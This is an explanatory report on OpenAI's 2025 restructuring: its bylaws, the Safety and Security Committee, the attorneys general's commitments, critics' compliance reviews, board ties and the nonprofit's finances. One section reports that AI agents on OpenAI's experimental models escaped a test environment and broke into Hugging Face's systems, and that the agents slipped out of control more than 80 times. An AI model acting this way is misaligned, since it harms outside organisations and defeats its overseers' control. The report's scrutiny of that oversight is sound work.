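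The nonprofit now has less direct control over the chief executive. New bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to agree before the company can fire him, according to trial evidence reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. If the PBC's directors refused to fire him, the nonprofit would have to replace some of them first.

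### Who decides on safety

The most important new term, in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". On these issues, the term replaces the ordinary duty to balance interests, which was the main weakness critics had found in the May plan. Directors deciding whether a model is safe to release must ignore the revenue at stake, but they still balance interests when they set prices or decide how to lobby governments. Many decisions, such as how fast to train the next model, involve both safety and commerce, and the agreements don't specify which rule applies to them.

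The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the nonprofit and keeps the power it had before the recapitalization to require safety measures or halt a release, even when a model falls within the applicable risk thresholds. The agreement adds a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The attorney general must receive a copy of the contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A board resolution of September 15, 2024 describes that authority more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when the deal closed.

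The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend every PBC board and committee meeting and receives the information its directors regularly get. All the nonprofit's other directors, including Altman, also joined the PBC's board, which made the two boards virtually identical, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this is meant "to avoid fragmented governance". But it weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss PBC directors, because most of the people who would have to use that power would be judging themselves.

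The attorneys general only partly addressed this. A second director had to leave the PBC's board within a year, and directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's own chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who counts as independent.

The PBC also has to publish the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions". This brought the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment into the new structure. However, the commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation, where, according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be to bind the PBC legally. The nonprofit lost its promised authority over AGI and has only its general powers to appoint directors and oversee safety. Microsoft's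 rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

### What the 26% and the warrant are worth

In January 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit owned 26% of a company valued at about $500 billion, a stake worth about $130 billion. By June 2026 the company's valuation had reached $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

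The nonprofit had given up its right to profits above the cap. Its 26% stake gains value even if OpenAI's profits stay well below the cap, but it could be worth far less than the old right if profits rose far above the cap.

The warrant makes up some of that difference. It entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of nearly 17% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, the PBC would have to be worth more than $5 trillion by then, and the nonprofit's original 26% would be worth more than $1.3 trillion. The PBC will probably issue new shares, so its total value would have to rise even further for the share price to increase tenfold.

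According to OpenAI, the warrant's payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires at 15 years. If the price passed the target in year ten but fell back below it before the warrant expired, the nonprofit would apparently receive nothing from the warrant. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the nonprofit would receive, so outsiders could not work out what the warrant was worth.

The nonprofit also gets free use of the PBC's research, models and staff where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

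### How the attorneys general can monitor OpenAI

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware's PBC law requires. Not For Private Gain (2026) expected the first report around the deal's first anniversary.

California's attorney general can meet members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior PBC managers every quarter. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review these proposals at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

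The California agreement is a contract that neither side can end alone, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It gives the attorney general specific promises to enforce, in addition to the general duties of a charity's directors. But the attorney general cannot veto a change during the notice period. If the nonprofit's board agreed to weaken its own control, the attorney general would have three weeks to persuade the board otherwise or go to court.

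## How have critics judged the result, and how has the nonprofit used its powers since?

The attorneys general obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI in October 2025. The coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed them the following month and called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, mainly because PBC directors had to put the mission first on safety and the nonprofit could halt a release. It still thought the public had lost compared with the 2019 structure, because the nonprofit no longer managed the business. It also called the end of the nonprofit's promised authority over AGI "a poignant loss", though it conceded that this authority would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

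The coalition could not tell whether the nonprofit had gained or lost financially, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the warrant or the latest profit caps. It also worried that the warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises tenfold, would give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. The warrant does create that incentive, but so did the old structure, under which the nonprofit would have received everything above the cap and so stood to gain most from extreme commercial success.

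The coalition's verdict on public oversight was mixed, because the nonprofit that the attorneys general supervise now controls less, but they have specific promises to enforce.

California Attorney General Bonta defended the deal on the day it closed, saying the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". OpenAI stressed the money, describing the nonprofit as "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success".

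Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The trial did not test that accusation because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. However, witnesses did testify about how the nonprofit worked under the new arrangement.

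### Compliance after a year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 commitments, using public information.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Nonprofit holds the Class N stock; Charter remains published |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Safety committee's approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
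| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule on safety; staff and resources for the nonprofit; majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Second director on the nonprofit's board only; first annual report |

The coalition found no definite breach, but its "presumed" ratings mostly mean that nobody outside OpenAI had seen evidence either way. The three doubtful items concern OpenAI's conduct, which outsiders can't check by reading its certificate of incorporation. The PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission could answer some of these questions, but OpenAI had not yet published it when the coalition wrote.

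The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, was harsher. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The Report Card was probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, which the Economic Security Project describes as a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. Its publisher mentions having written to Bonta in May 2026, and Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI wrote to him that month. EyesOnOpenAI wants an independent charity to hold the nonprofit's assets, so it would be unlikely to approve of any arrangement that left OpenAI's directors in charge of them.

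The two assessments appear to conflict over the mission, but they seem to be discussing different texts. According to the Report Card, OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, whereas Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The Report Card's claim most likely refers to the summary of the mission in OpenAI's tax filings, which used to include the word "safely". The 2018 Charter's version of the mission, which the PBC adopted, never included that word. The shorter summary may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not change what the directors must pursue. Their legal duty on safety comes from the separate clause in the PBC's certificate.

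The Report Card also criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams "since" the restructuring. But OpenAI dissolved them over roughly two years, according to the Report Card's own more detailed account, so some were gone before the deal closed.

### Delays requested by the safety committee

The best evidence that the nonprofit has real power comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. He testified on May 12, 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

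Kolter is the person best placed to know, and his sworn testimony shows that the committee does more than receive briefings. In the quoted testimony, he does not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it is hard to tell how much more it does. Some of the delays may have come before October 2025, since the committee is older than the PBC. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for anything very burdensome.

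Even so, the delays count against the broadest criticism of OpenAI's structure. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a guest report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose corporate structures differ. She concluded that all three ultimately follow the market and settle "any tensions in favor of financial interest". "Any" is too strong if a committee of part-time directors twice held up a commercial product on safety grounds. Her comparison supports a more modest conclusion, that an unusual structure is not enough by itself to keep a company to its mission. It can't show how the same company would have behaved without that structure, because all three face similar competition and costs.

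### Who supports the committee?

The committee's members have other jobs, so they need staff to examine what the company tells them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to do this. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads its grants on AI resilience. By September the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

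Company employees may be helping the committee, since the nonprofit has free use of the PBC's staff, but the contract for this support is not public. If the committee does rely on them, it depends on the people it supervises for its information, a problem the old board also had in 2023.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, added to these doubts at the trial. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor replied that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said research was not its role. Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer.

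That reading may be slightly unfair to Taylor, because the question was about research, and a board committee can supervise safety work without doing any itself. But he mentioned only grants when describing the body that appoints the PBC's directors and can stop its releases.

### Two independent votes out of eleven

OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 it added two directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but put them on both boards. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he and Kolter are the only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors who are not also on the PBC's board.

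The Report Card dismisses the appointment as a last-minute publicity move after the summer's safety failures. But OpenAI made the appointment about six weeks before the deadline, and could have met the same requirement with someone who had no interest in safety. Christiano's expertise should help the nonprofit's board question what the company tells it. His vote matters less, because removing a PBC director takes six votes if the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority. He and Kolter would need four colleagues to vote to remove someone they serve with on the PBC's board.

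Many of those colleagues also have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Nubank and BNY are customers. Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes, according to the Report Card. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate that contract, and the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into Altman's business interests.

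These ties could matter in court, though they do not prove that anyone neglected the mission. Section 365 protects directors only when their decisions are disinterested, so a director with a personal stake in a deal could lose that protection.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had entered other organizations' systems, but Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

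Before the attack, managers and researchers had made several safety decisions of the kind that the mission-only rule covers and the SSC exists to oversee. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed one of OpenAI's own servers, which staff repaired before restarting the tests on July 7.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes. Either the company failed to give its overseers the information they most needed, or the committee knew about the escapes and did not stop the tests. The evidence so far doesn't favor either explanation. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, which could settle the question if OpenAI publishes the findings.

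The attack also exposed a limit to the committee's best-known power: halting a release cannot prevent harm that a model causes while the company is still testing it. The committee's formal authority is wider, covering safety practices in both "model development and deployment", but every intervention Kolter described in the quoted testimony came before a release.

OpenAI responded in August by tightening its safeguards and pausing much of the work on Astra, its next major model, which it thought might have critical hacking capabilities. That sacrifice is some evidence that the company can put safety ahead of speed. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for the pause but objected that the company was improvising. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, dated from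 April 2025 and still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

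The lawsuit appears to rest on general law rather than on the restructuring agreements. The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and a law that allows public officials to act against a public nuisance. Bonta could have brought both claims against a company that had never been a charity. The complaint's introduction does not mention the agreements.

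Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

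Bonta blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is close to accusing the directors of breaking the mission-only rule, so it is more striking that his introduction does not mention the agreements. One likely reason is that to show a breach of that rule, he would probably need evidence of what the directors considered when they made a decision. By contrast, he can try to prove a misleading statement or a dangerous test from the company's publications and technical records. The rule's scope is also uncertain because, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, the PBC's certificate does not define "safety and security decisions". The attorneys general specified that these include everything the SSC decides, but that does not settle what must go to the committee.

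The complaint's introduction refers to the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI" and contains no separate accusation that the nonprofit failed to supervise the company. The case may therefore end without a ruling on whether the nonprofit's directors did their duty.

The lawsuit also raises doubts about the monitoring that the agreements set up. Bonta's office has the right to quarterly meetings with PBC managers, but he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, a year of access under the agreement did not give him a full account of the incidents he most wanted to understand.

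### Grants, shares and the planned listing

The restructuring left the nonprofit with a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. In March, the nonprofit had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of that value. United States law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% a year, which would be around $10 billion, but that rule does not bind the OpenAI Foundation. At $1 billion a year, the nonprofit would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it pledged for health and AI resilience when the deal closed.

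OpenAI's own forecasts make the nonprofit's slow start harder to excuse, even though the organization is new and almost all its wealth is in shares of a private company. Altman said in August that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he believes that, the nonprofit has little reason to spread its work on AI resilience over decades. Not For Private Gain also asked whether the nonprofit was spending some of its money on the company's behalf. In June the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their corporate funds.

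The nonprofit would probably have to sell shares to spend much faster. Fortune wrote that it could sell its whole stake and still control the board through the Class N stock. It would still appoint directors, but it would lose the ordinary shares that help it protect them from removal by other shareholders.

New investment has already weakened that protection somewhat. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and the coalition estimates that the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3% if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount. If the certificate requires two-thirds of all shares to remove a director, doing so against the nonprofit's wishes would then take about 86% of the shares it does not own, down from 90%. If the certificate requires two-thirds of the votes cast, the figure falls from about 70% to 57%.

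A stock market listing could dilute the stake further. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to weaken the Class N powers, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also serve the PBC, which wants to list.
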